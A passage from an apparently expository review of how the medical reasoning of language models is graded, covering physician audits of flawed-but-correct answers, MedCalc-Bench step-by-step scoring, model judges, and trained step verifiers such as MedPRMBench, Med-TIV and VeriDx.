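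Moëll and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the other 93 answers, the correct ones, as sound. They tabulate only four of those cases and give no grading results for the rest, so the remark is weak evidence of how common sound reasoning was. In one of the four, DeepSeek R1 reasoned well about a pregnant woman with a bladder infection. It ruled out one antibiotic because of resistance, another as unnecessarily broad and a third as unsafe in pregnancy, then chose nitrofurantoin.

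The seven errors included a rare case of the opposite mismatch. In a question about a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile, the chain of thought settled on the correct answer, an abnormality in the development of the pancreas, but the model then gave the letter of another option as its final answer. Elsewhere the same paper attributes this error to anchoring, or sticking with a first impression, in this case a blocked duodenum.

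The two descriptions can hardly both fully explain the same mistake. The paper also contradicts itself on an enzyme question, describing hexokinase as having a low maximum rate in one passage and a high one in another. Expert graders make mistakes too, which is another reason to use more than one.

In the GPT-5.2 audit, Diyasena and colleagues used the first part of the examination for membership of the Royal College of Physicians, which British doctors take on the way to becoming specialists. They put each question three times to a fast mode and three times to a slower "Thinking" mode. The fast mode was 94.8% accurate and the Thinking mode 97.2%. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced an answer, compared each wrong answer with the official rationale and identified where the explanation first went wrong.

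The fast mode's errors often involved misreading the question or favouring a familiar diagnosis. The Thinking mode's errors were more varied, and a larger share involved faulty or incomplete reasoning. With 46 errors in total, these differences are only suggestive. Diyasena and colleagues warn that students can absorb misconceptions from plausible explanations, but they did not classify the explanations behind any of the 1,112 correct answers.

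A random sample would close much of this gap. If physicians read 100 correct answers chosen at random and found no flaws, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of flawed answers was below 3%. None of the three audits did this, so there is no figure for 2026 models that is directly comparable to the 35.5% from 2024.

### Questions that penalise sound reasoning

Liu and colleagues traced each of the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong to the commercial question bank it came from, and found that 26 of them (41%) were faulty in the MedQA version. Fourteen lacked a figure needed for the answer. The other 12 were ambiguous and had since been corrected in the question banks.

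One of the ambiguous questions is about a three-month-old with a heart murmur and trouble feeding. The test-taker must choose the abnormality associated with the likely cause, and the answer marked correct is a deletion on chromosome 22. A later version in the question bank adds that the baby develops muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, a sign of low calcium that points to this deletion. Without that detail, a model could reasonably argue for another option, the mother's drinking during pregnancy, and be marked wrong.

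Removing the 26 faulty questions raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. The language-model audit of answer keys mentioned earlier also found many faults, but tracing questions to their source provides stronger evidence because the publishers had corrected the ambiguous ones themselves.

A model can also earn an undeserved mark on a question that is missing its image. Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong, so nobody knows how many of its 1,210 correct answers were to questions with missing images. GPT-5.2 flagged six of the 26 faulty questions, while o1 and OpenAI's o3-mini flagged none.

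That left 37 genuine errors, which two reviewers sorted into four groups. In 11, the model gave too much weight to a minor detail and too little to an important one. For example, it focused on an elderly man's asbestos exposure and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking, which pointed to lung cancer. Another 11 errors concerned treatment, nine diagnosis, and six ethics or statistics.

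The researchers gave the same 37 questions to three other models, which got between 38% and 49% right. Their errors fell into the same four groups in different proportions. Misjudging the importance of details accounted for 30% of o1's errors but only 13% of DeepSeek R1's. The comparison used only questions that o1 had failed, so it does not show which model reasons best overall.

Some of these faults could easily have produced a correct answer on another question. In one case, the correct answer depended on a chain of links from an antibody deficiency to a vitamin deficiency, but o3-mini chose the only option that mentioned antibodies. The matching word is a shortcut, a cue that can predict the correct answer without the medical evidence the question is meant to test. This shortcut would have worked on any question where the matching option happened to be right, and an audit of wrong answers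 would have missed it there.

### Errors in reading real patients' notes

Patients' records are messier than examination questions. Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, had GPT-4 answer questions about real cancer patients. They developed a classification of errors using 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses about 24 prostate-cancer notes. Some questions required only finding information in the note, while others required interpreting it or recommending care. Two annotators read every chain of thought and looked for the first step that departed from valid clinical reasoning.

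Physicians found an error in 23.1% of responses. Most were errors of reasoning, which affected 19.7% of responses, and the rest were failures to understand the question or the note. Even simply finding information went wrong in about 20% to 27% of responses on the prostate notes. The paper gives an error rate of 27.4% for the first 600 responses but analyses 129 erroneous ones, which would be 21.5%, so the rates are probably uncertain by several points.

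The annotators agreed with each other far more closely than the image quiz graders did, with a kappa of at least 0.85. They had detailed rules with examples for each type of error, while the quiz graders had short definitions of three marks. This suggests that much of the disagreement over the quiz came from vague criteria, although judging pictures may also be harder. Strict rules make graders agree more, but the graders can still all be wrong if the rules are poor.

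Many of the labels, such as anchoring and confirmation bias, come from research on human thinking, but the annotators applied them to features of the text. "Confirmation bias", for instance, meant that the model had skipped the step of checking whether a piece of information was appropriate for the answer. The label does not establish that anything like the human bias occurred inside the model.

The study also tested whether flawed reasoning matters for patients. Two clinicians rated 487 recommendations from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (clinically optimal) and compared them with US cancer guidelines. Recommendations with reasoning errors received significantly lower ratings and departed from the guidelines more often. The lowest ratings were linked to anchoring, confirmation bias and omitting important information.

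That is useful evidence against dismissing flawed steps as cosmetic, although part of the link is unavoidable because a bad recommendation usually has a bad step behind it. Kenaston and colleagues do not report how many good recommendations had reasoning errors, even though the classification has a category, premature closure, for reaching an appropriate answer without enough evidence. They also did not have clinicians answer the same questions for comparison.

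## Scoring every step of a clinical calculation

Physicians who grade explanations disagree partly because nobody has written down what the steps should be. Medical calculations largely avoid that problem. To estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, a model has to choose a formula, find the right values in the notes and do the arithmetic. The formula is public, the values are in the notes and the arithmetic has one correct result, so a grader can check each step separately.

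### MedCalc-Bench and its 5% tolerance

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 cases based on 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use. Each case has a patient note, averaging about 530 words, and a question that asks for one value without giving answer options. Thirty-six of the calculators are equations, and the other 19 add up points for criteria, as the HEART score for chest pain does.

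Dates and point scores must match the answer key exactly. For the other equations, which cover 607 of the cases, the marking program accepts any number within 5% of the key. GPT-4 had the best accuracy in 2024, scoring 50.9% when the prompt included a worked example for the same calculator and 37.9% without it.

A tolerance makes sense because people round differently, but 5% of the answer can be large compared with what the formula contributes to it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, give a case of this. A man of 57 with a diabetic foot has a blood sodium of 127 mEq/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. High glucose dilutes the sodium, and the question asks for a value corrected by this equation:

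corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

The right answer is 137.2. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used the coefficient from an older version of the correction and did not subtract 100 from 527. The benchmark accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so the answer earned full marks.

The test would hardly ever catch this mistake. For a patient with the same measured sodium, the wrong formula's result stays within 5% of the correct one until glucose reaches about 1,270 mg/dL. At a glucose of 300, both formulas give 131.8, so even a tolerance of zero would miss the error, and a grader would have to check the formula itself to find it.

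### Four checks and two measures

Wang and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-chat to grade four steps of each response. It compares the formula with a reference library and the extracted values with the benchmark's annotations, where one missing or wrong value fails the step. It then checks the arithmetic without access to the reference, so that a wrong formula or input does not fail this step too. Finally, it compares the final answer with the answer key. A case passes only if all four steps pass.

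Wang and colleagues summarise the results with two measures. Conditional correctness is the share of cases that pass a step, out of those that passed every earlier step. First-error attribution is the share of all failed cases in which that step was the first to go wrong. Suppose that a model attempts 100 cases:

| Step | Cases still correct on arrival | First error here | Conditional correctness | Share of first errors |
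|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 100 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Value extraction | 80 | 12 | 85% | 30% |
| Arithmetic | 68 | 8 | 88% | 20% |
| Final answer | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sixty cases pass, matching the product of the conditional rates. Half of the failures begin at the formula, but perfect formula selection would raise the total only to about 75, because five of the 20 corrected cases would still fail at extraction or arithmetic if the rates for those steps stayed the same.

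First-error attribution also makes later steps look better than they are, because a case that fails at the formula never counts against extraction. Khandekar and colleagues likewise recorded only the earliest error in their error analysis, which can make their results misleading. When GPT-4 received a worked example, the share of its failures attributed to arithmetic rose from 13% to 33%. Much of that rise occurred because the example fixed earlier steps, so more cases reached the arithmetic. Among the cases that reached it, the share with correct arithmetic, calculated from the same figures, fell only from about 83% to 76%.

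### GPT-4o's fall from 62.7% to 43.6%

The headline result in *From Scores to Steps* is that GPT-4o's accuracy drops from 62.7% to 43.6% under step-by-step scoring, though the two measurements also differ in other ways. If hidden errors accounted for the whole drop, about 30% of the answers previously marked correct would be flawed-but-correct, close to the 35.5% that physicians found on the image quiz.

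The 43.6% can be reconstructed from GPT-4o's results when it reasoned step by step without a worked example. It passed 43.07% of the point-score cases and 43.93% of the equation cases, which fit 146 of 339 and 264 of 601, or 410 of 940 in total. The 62.7% appears only in the abstract, and the paper gives no table or method for it. It may come from a different prompt, since a worked example raised GPT-4o's score to about 57% under the strict scoring.

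Wang and colleagues also removed 108 of the 1,048 cases after a clinical review, many because the answer key was wrong. One calculator's key gave every woman an extra point for the risk of blood clots, and another's was in milliseconds although the question asked for seconds. In about 45 cases with negative answers, the upper and lower limits were swapped, so the program rejected every response. Removing such cases should raise a model's score. If GPT-4o had failed all 108, its score would have risen from 62.7% to 69.9% on the remaining 940, and the drop to explain would be larger than the headline drop.

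The tolerance also changed. An answer with two decimal places must now fall within 0.005 of the value in the answer key, so a model that rounds a number partway through can fail even if its reasoning is sound. It is unclear how strictly the judge applied this rule, because the published prompt allows rounding to the nearest whole number and "reasonable computational deviations".

The drop therefore doesn't show how many step errors were hidden. Finding that number would require taking the same responses to the same cases and counting those that fell within the old tolerance but failed an earlier step. Wang and colleagues say there were many and describe the sodium case in detail, but they give no total.

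Mistakes by the judge could also explain part of the drop. To check this, two medical experts graded 46 questions from five calculators, and the researchers calculated how often the grades matched.

| Step | Judge and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| Value extraction | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Arithmetic | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Final answer | 97.8% | 95.7% |

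The judge did worst at extraction, the step that depends most on understanding the note. With only 46 questions, the true figure for that step could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, so the judge may be no worse than a second expert. Because a case must pass all four steps, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of sound work at each step would pass only 81% of flawless cases.

### Looking up the formula and running code

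Once grading shows which step fails, a developer can repair it. Wang and colleagues built a system called MedRaC that repairs two steps without further training of the model. It retrieves the formula from a library and adds it to the prompt, and it has the model write a short Python program that calculates the answer. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, passed 31% of cases unaided and 65% with MedRaC. With MedRaC, its pass rate fell to 26% when the retrieval was removed and to 53% when the code was removed.

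Most of the remaining errors were of a different kind. The table shows how many the judge found in the work of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Type of error | Unaided | With MedRaC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 170 | −78% |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 | −83% |
| Wrong value extracted | 301 | 237 | −21% |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 223 | −27% |

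The size of the arithmetic problem depends on which model judges it. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as judge, running code raised conditional correctness for arithmetic from 76.5% to 97.8%. With GPT-4.1 as judge, it rose only from 96.4% to 99.0%, which would make the code almost unnecessary.

Neither repair helps the model read the note, and a program that calculates perfectly will still return a wrong result if it is given a wrong value. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL at an emergency admission six days later. The question called for the emergency value, but the model GLM-4.7 used the earlier one. This error doubles his estimated creatinine clearance in the Cockcroft-Gault formula, from about 30 to 61 mL/min, and makes his failing kidneys look fairly healthy.

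Krohn-Grimberghe argues that reading errors like this are the only ones in the benchmark that provide much evidence about clinical ability. Doctors look up formulas, so a test that requires a model to remember them mostly measures memory. Putting the calculator's specification in the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The argument is convincing for a hospital system with built-in calculators, but weaker for someone who asks a chatbot for a corrected sodium, because that person gets whatever formula the model recalls. The same audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, including a misspelling that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

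By October 2026, the best systems scored about 86% on a corrected version of the benchmark. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write and test one program for each of the 55 calculators. A much smaller model, trained for the purpose, then read the notes and filled in the inputs. This combination answered 86.7% of 1,100 cases correctly, and they cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to Python. Training may also help. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) describes a model that improved through reinforcement learning on calculation tasks.

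Of the 146 failures Zhong and colleagues traced, 80 involved a wrong input. In the other 66, the inputs were right but the program or its output was wrong. One program, meant to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into dexamethasone, a stronger steroid, searched the drug's name for "cortisone" first. It found the word inside "hydrocortisone" and treated the drug as the weaker cortisone, giving 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Code performs the same steps every time, so this kind of error recurs for every patient on that drug.

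### When nobody names the calculator

Later benchmarks routinely report scores for separate stages. *CMedCalc-Bench* (Zhang, Zhu and Wu, 2025) separates extraction from computation in more than 1,000 Chinese cases covering 69 calculators. Two benchmarks from 2026 add the step of deciding what to calculate, which MedCalc-Bench mostly leaves out. MedCalc-Bench questions usually name the calculator, whereas a doctor is more likely to ask about a patient's risk of stroke.

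*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. Some cases need several calculators, and in others the output of one is an input to the next. Using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, MedRaC got 75.4% of scores right when the question named a single calculator, 13.7% when the question gave only a clinical goal and several calculators applied, and none of the 62 chained cases. In the earlier tests by Wang and colleagues, retrieval always placed the right formula among the top two results, even in a library of 785, but those questions named the calculation needed.

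MedCalc-Pro also hints at how common flawed-but-correct answers are in calculation. On the single-calculator cases, gpt-oss-120b, using Zhao and colleagues' framework, got 80.2% of final scores right but only 53.6% of the inputs. If the second figure is an average over cases, at least 33% of the right scores had one or more inputs marked wrong. Some of those inputs were probably harmless. The HEART score gives one point for any age from 45 to 64, so misreading 60 as 50 does not change the score. Others may have been labelling differences that a strict comparison counted as errors. Zhao and colleagues do not break the gap down by cause.

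Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedMCP-Calc*, also make the model find the data. In each of 118 scenarios, it has to query a simulated hospital database, work out which calculators apply and compute the results, with web search and Python available. They tested 23 models, the strongest of which were from 2025.

| Model | Right calculators chosen | Required data found | Calculated results correct |
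|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% |

Each column is averaged separately, not conditional on success in the others, so a low score in the last column partly reflects failures in the other two. Avoidable arithmetic errors probably contributed too. GPT-5 ran Python about once in every 17 scenarios, although it was provided for these calculations, while Claude Opus 4.5 ran it about four times per scenario. GPT-5 scored above 95% on MedQA, where the question supplies the data.

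### Why diagnosis is harder to divide into steps

Step-by-step scoring works for calculators because their designers have already decided which findings matter, how much each one counts and how to combine them. Nobody has done this for most diagnoses. One doctor might start assessing the young woman's breast lump with her age and another with how freely the lump moves, and either could reason well without mentioning her skin. If the steps have no fixed order, no step can be identified as the first to fail, so conditional correctness can't be calculated. Many steps are also matters of degree, and a pass-or-fail mark can't show that a doctor gave a mother's breast cancer slightly too much weight.

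Even clinical calculators sometimes require judgement. One HEART score case from Zhong and colleagues describes a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The answer key counts high cholesterol as a third risk factor because he takes the drug, which gives a score of 5. The model didn't make that inference and answered 4, which Zhong and colleagues classify as an extraction error. But doctors prescribe statins to many people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol, so the model's answer is defensible. Both scores also put him in the same moderate-risk group.

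The Wells score for a blood clot in the leg leaves even more to judgement, because it subtracts two points if another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot. A program can do the subtraction, but whoever fills in that item has to weigh every plausible explanation for the swollen leg, and no reference formula exists for that.

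## Automatic checking of medical reasoning steps

Physicians can assess judgements that no formula covers, but they take a long time to do it. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported that their experts needed about 62 hours to grade 500 rationales, or more than seven minutes each. At that rate, grading one model's rationales for the 1,273 test questions in MedQA would take about 157 hours, and the grading would have to be repeated for every new version of the model. GPT-4o-mini graded the same 500 rationales in 52 minutes for 80 cents.

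A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It needs something to compare the reasoning with, and researchers have tried physicians' explanations, examples of marked errors, and lists of what each diagnosis requires. Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are a hard test for any of these methods, because nothing in the final answer indicates that a step is wrong.

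### Comparison with an expert's explanation

Zhou and colleagues built MedThink-Bench from 500 difficult questions in ten existing question sets, including MedQA and MedXpertQA. Ten medical experts picked questions that need several steps of reasoning and wrote those steps out. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third settled any disagreement. A model's reasoning can then be compared with the agreed steps, called the reference rationale.

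The judging method, LLM-w-Rationale, takes one expert step at a time. The judge reads the question, the model's whole rationale and that step, then answers yes or no to whether the rationale supports the step. The score for the question is

R = expert steps that the rationale supports ÷ all expert steps

Suppose the reference for the breast-lump question has four steps: cancer is rare at 19, a mobile lump suggests a benign tumour, the skin and lymph nodes are normal, and fibroadenoma is therefore most likely. The order of the steps doesn't matter, but a rationale that leaves out the skin and lymph nodes scores 0.75, even if its reasoning is sound. Any valid argument that uses different steps from the reference loses marks in the same way.

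The formula also deducts nothing for false statements. A rationale could include all four steps, add that a mother's cancer makes a benign tumour more likely, and still score 1.0. The score therefore measures completeness better than soundness. The human graders also counted how many necessary steps were present, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether either would penalise an extra false claim.

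The table shows how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared with the experts across twelve models.

| Grader | Average scores given to the models | Correlation with experts on individual answers | Agreement with experts' ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | – | – |
| Judge with reference rationale | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without it | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

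Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the judge with the reference reversed only four. Without the reference, it reversed 31, hardly better than a random order. Older metrics that compare the wording of two texts did no better at ranking the models.

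The judge without the reference had the question and the answer, but it had to determine which steps were necessary. It gave almost every rationale a high mark. This is a good reason to distrust a judge given only the answer key, since a rationale that reaches the correct answer can easily look complete. Zhou and colleagues did not test the same judge without the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much access to the answer contributed to the leniency.

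Even with the reference, the judge failed to detect many missing steps. Its published error rates imply that it detected about 83% of those in the rationales of Med42-70B, the model with the lowest expert score, but only about 68% for MedGemma-27B, which had the highest. These are estimates from averages, but they suggest that the judge may be least reliable on the best rationales, where the remaining gaps are probably subtler.

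In one case, the judge gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and then rejected. In another, it reported missing information that the experts had found in the rationale. The choice of judge also affected the scores. As judges, larger models gave the rationales of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small models gave them 0.70 to 0.89.

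### When the best reasoner is not the most accurate model

The twelve models rank very differently on reasoning than on accuracy. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score but answered 38.4% of the questions correctly. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, an open medical model, also scored higher than o3 on reasoning, but its accuracy was 49.0%. The correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores averaged only 0.44.

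Zhou and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that wrong answers can contain partly valid reasoning and that flawed reasoning can lead to right answers. They give one example of a right answer with flawed reasoning, which the step-by-step comparison exposed. But their overall results combine right and wrong answers, so it remains unknown how often the judge catches flawed reasoning when the answer is right.

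The length of the rationales may also explain part of the mismatch. A longer rationale is more likely to mention each expert step. OpenAI does not show users o3's full chain of thought, so the judge may have seen only a brief account of more complete reasoning.

Reasoning scores seem harder to inflate by memorising questions. About 25% of the questions showed signs of having been in MedGemma's training data. On 200 questions with no such signs, its accuracy fell noticeably while its reasoning score hardly changed.

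MedGemma's results also show that a model can cover most of the necessary steps and still choose the wrong answer. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) illustrates how this happens by comparing a physician's rationale with one from Llama-3.3-70B for a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swelled after a football hit him in the face. He had had similar attacks before.

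Both rationales identified angioedema, a swelling of the deeper layers of the skin. The physician inferred from the repeated attacks after minor injuries that the man had the hereditary form, in which the body lacks a protein called C1-esterase inhibitor. Fresh frozen plasma supplies that protein, so the physician chose it. Llama mentioned that plasma may help in hereditary cases but chose epinephrine, which works much less well for them. Llama had most of the relevant facts but didn't infer that the man had the hereditary form, and a score that counts every step equally would barely reflect that error.

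Merenda and colleagues also sorted 150 questions by the kind of inference they require. Every model struggled with induction, which here means drawing a general conclusion from observations. But all 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, where some answer keys are disputable, and from a subset that fewer than half of the systems in earlier tests had answered correctly. The models may therefore have struggled with these particular questions rather than with induction in general. Because the comparison scored only final answers, we also can't tell whether a model that answered correctly used the intended kind of inference.

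### Training a model to mark each step

Reference rationales are expensive because physicians have to write one for every question. A step verifier, a model trained to mark each reasoning step as right or wrong, can check reasoning on questions for which no physician has written a rationale. When developers use its marks to train another model or to select answers, they call the verifier a process reward model.

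In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created a large set of marked steps for training and testing such verifiers. They began with a correct chain of reasoning for each question, written by experts or generated by language models. Models then planted errors of 14 types, such as changing a number, inventing a finding or removing a safety check, and 86 physicians in China reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted chain, and 113,910 marked steps.

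One corrupted chain concerns a patient with an immature teratoma, a type of tumour. Step 5 gives a result for AFP, a substance that some tumours release into the blood. The case contains no such result, so a good verifier would flag the step. The invented result reappears in steps 8 and 9, but the chain still ends with the correct diagnosis.

After each step, the verifier calculates one score for a plus sign (correct) and another for a minus sign (wrong). It converts the two scores, z₊ and z₋, into a probability:

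P(step is correct) = e^z₊ ÷ (e^z₊ + e^z₋)

If the scores after step 5 were 1 for plus and 3 for minus, the probability of a plus would be 0.12, and the step would count as wrong because that is below 0.5. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the marks in the data and adjusts the model to make the right sign more probable. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, in this way on another 6,870 questions. They also trained a version half that size and compared both with models that had only received instructions.

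| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, instructions only | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Meditron3-8B, instructions only | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 83.0% | 89.8% |

QwQ-32B caught the most errors in this table because it flagged almost every step, so its flags would be useless. GPT-5.4, the best of the 20 models that received only instructions, flagged 79.0% of wrong steps. On a combined measure that also penalises false alarms, it scored 75.4%, compared with 86.6% for the trained Qwen3-8B.

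The trained model flagged 97.5% of steps with an altered number but only 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite and 68.8% of those with a missing safety check. Omissions are probably harder to detect because there is no false sentence to flag. The verifier has to identify what should have come earlier and detect that it is missing.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing correct answers with flawed reasoning in a subset of 700 corrupted chains, which have mild errors but unchanged final answers. Eight of nine leading models scored lower on this subset than on the whole test, by 1.5 points on average, and GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower. A correct final answer therefore seems to make planted errors only slightly harder to find. However, these scores are for the combined measure, not the share of errors caught, and the mildness of the errors may explain the drop equally well.

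### Planted errors and natural ones

The trained verifier flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of corrupted chains and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of correct ones. If it did as well in practice, physicians would have far fewer rationales to read. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers and 80 of them have flawed reasoning, the 8% estimated earlier for a model with 95% accuracy. The verifier would flag about 74 of those 80 and 18 of the other 920, so physicians could read 92 rationales instead of 1,000 and miss about six flawed ones.

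Natural errors are probably harder to catch. The corrupted chains in the benchmark and its training data averaged 3.3 wrong steps out of 9.6, and 97% of the corrupted test chains had major or critical errors under the benchmark's own rule. A real chain that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning may contain only one wrong step. The verifier also flagged a smaller share of the wrong steps in chains based on models' reasoning (69%) than in those based on experts' explanations (81%), and in practice a verifier would have to check models' reasoning.

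In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier on both kinds of error. Their system reads patients' records, predicts outcomes such as death within a year, and explains each prediction. To train the verifier, they had GPT-4o-mini corrupt three to seven steps of each explanation in 30 different ways. The errors included invented findings, wrong dates and vague claims. On explanations for other patients, the verifier scored a correct step higher than a corrupted one about 98% of the time.

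Li and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-70B write ten explanations for each of 300 patients, without planting any errors. The verifier ranked each patient's ten explanations by multiplying the probabilities of their steps, and a model judge checked whether each explanation's reasoning was consistent.

| Verifier's rank | Explanations that passed the judge's check |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 57% |
| 4 | 51% |
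| 7 | 54% |
| 10 (worst) | 42% |

The verifier was somewhat able to identify the worst explanation, but it ranked the rest poorly. The judge may be part of the reason, because it was also a language model and checked only whether the reasoning followed from the evidence quoted in the explanation. Li and colleagues call the verifier a preliminary screening tool, which seems right.

A verifier can also learn mistakes from its training labels. In MedPRMBench, a model-written reasoning chain could be used as the correct version if its final answer matched the answer key. If later checks missed a flaw in such a chain, a verifier trained on it would learn to accept that flaw.

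Zheng and colleagues also let language models overrule the physicians. When a physician corrected a label, three models voted on the correction, and the researchers dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the vote went against the physician. This probably removed some physicians' mistakes, but it may also have removed cases where the physician was right and the models were wrong, which are the cases a verifier most needs to learn from.

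Physicians' labels still improve the verifier. When Zheng and colleagues trained it without the physicians' review, the share of wrong steps it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and its false-alarm rate on correct chains rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The physicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69, close to the kappa for reasoning in the image-quiz audit.

### A verifier that searches the medical literature

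A verifier that relies on its own knowledge may approve a false claim because it has learned the same falsehood. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes Med-TIV, a verifier that can search medical documents. It reads a chain of reasoning, writes a search query and reads the documents returned, repeating the search as often as needed. It then writes a critique and gives a single verdict on whether the chain contains an error, rather than a probability for each step.

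Med-TIV learns from labels that mark a whole reasoning chain as correct or incorrect, which are much easier to obtain than labels for every step. During training, the model judges the same chain several times. An attempt earns one point if its verdict matches the label and it follows the required format. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's weight. If six of eight attempts earn the point, the average is 0.75, so the program reinforces each successful attempt with a weight of 0.25 and discourages each failure with a weight of −0.75. When all eight attempts get the same score, every weight is zero, so the program replaces that chain with another.

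Zhang and colleagues used Med-TIV to help choose among up to 32 answers from a small model. The model's accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA, relative to its accuracy without the verifier. This shows that Med-TIV helps select correct answers, but the gains do not measure how often it would detect correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, because the test counts those as successes.

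If the training labels depend on whether a chain reached the right answer, they could even reward the verifier for approving flawed reasoning that led to a correct answer. Searching the literature also helps only with general medical claims. It can't show that a patient's AFP result was invented, because that requires checking the chain against the case.

### Checking what a diagnosis requires

Omissions are easier to find with a list of the steps that should be there. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) bases that list on the diagnoses the model considers. If a model suggests pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, it must look for evidence of a clot on a scan, assess how dangerous the clot is, and consider other causes of breathlessness.

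VeriDx stores these obligations in a profile for each disease. The profile lists the typical picture, the findings for and against the disease, the conditions that resemble it, the essential tests, the information still to gather, and the criteria for settling on the diagnosis. A language model drew up the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease, and physicians reviewed them.

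To check a case, a language model extracts every diagnosis, piece of evidence and planned test from the reasoning. VeriDx matches each diagnosis to its profile and marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A missing test result leaves an obligation unresolved because it is not the same as a negative result. Ignoring a finding against the preferred diagnosis violates an obligation.

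This approach can catch some of the flaws that physicians found in correct answers. In the light-near dissociation case from the image quiz, a profile that listed the Argyll Robertson pupil as a similar condition would have exposed the lack of a sound reason for excluding it. Any reasoning that meets the obligations is also acceptable, so a valid alternative argument is less likely to lose marks than when it is compared with a reference rationale. But an experienced doctor can rightly skip a test when the diagnosis is obvious, so Cao and Chen treat the obligations as defaults that depend on the patient. A language model must then decide when an exception is reasonable.

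They tested VeriDx on 188 difficult respiratory cases from real patients. Each case unfolded in three stages, and the models received results only for the tests they had ordered. VeriDx could also repair a model's work by adding a missing test or alternative diagnosis, or by removing a diagnosis that the evidence contradicted. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Part of the work | GPT-5.5 alone | With VeriDx |
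|---|---|---|
| Revising diagnoses as results arrive | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Planning tests | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Evidence given for the diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Some of the improvement follows from the experiment's design, because VeriDx adds the tests that guidelines require and the planning score rewards tests that specialists considered necessary. Ordering more tests also gave the model more results, which could explain much of the improvement in final diagnoses. Language models extracted the claims, checked the obligations and scored the outcome, so a mistake at one stage could affect the next. Replacing the automatic profiles with specialist-written ones raised the score for revising diagnoses only from 0.68 to 0.71, so the profiles are probably not the main weakness.

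Cao and Chen do not report how many correct diagnoses violated an obligation. They could count these without new cases by separating their existing diagnoses into correct and incorrect ones and comparing the violations in each group.

### How many wrong steps lie behind correct answers

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, labelled natural errors in both correct and wrong answers. Their system, PULSE, checks the model's internal calculations for signs of error instead of its text. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and PULSE measures how sharply the internal representation of a reasoning step changes from one layer to the next. These changes tend to be more erratic when the step contains a factual error.

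PULSE found 86% of the wrong steps that Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, wrote when answering 300 MedMCQA questions. About half of the steps PULSE flagged were correct. This result is much weaker than those on planted errors, although the systems and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

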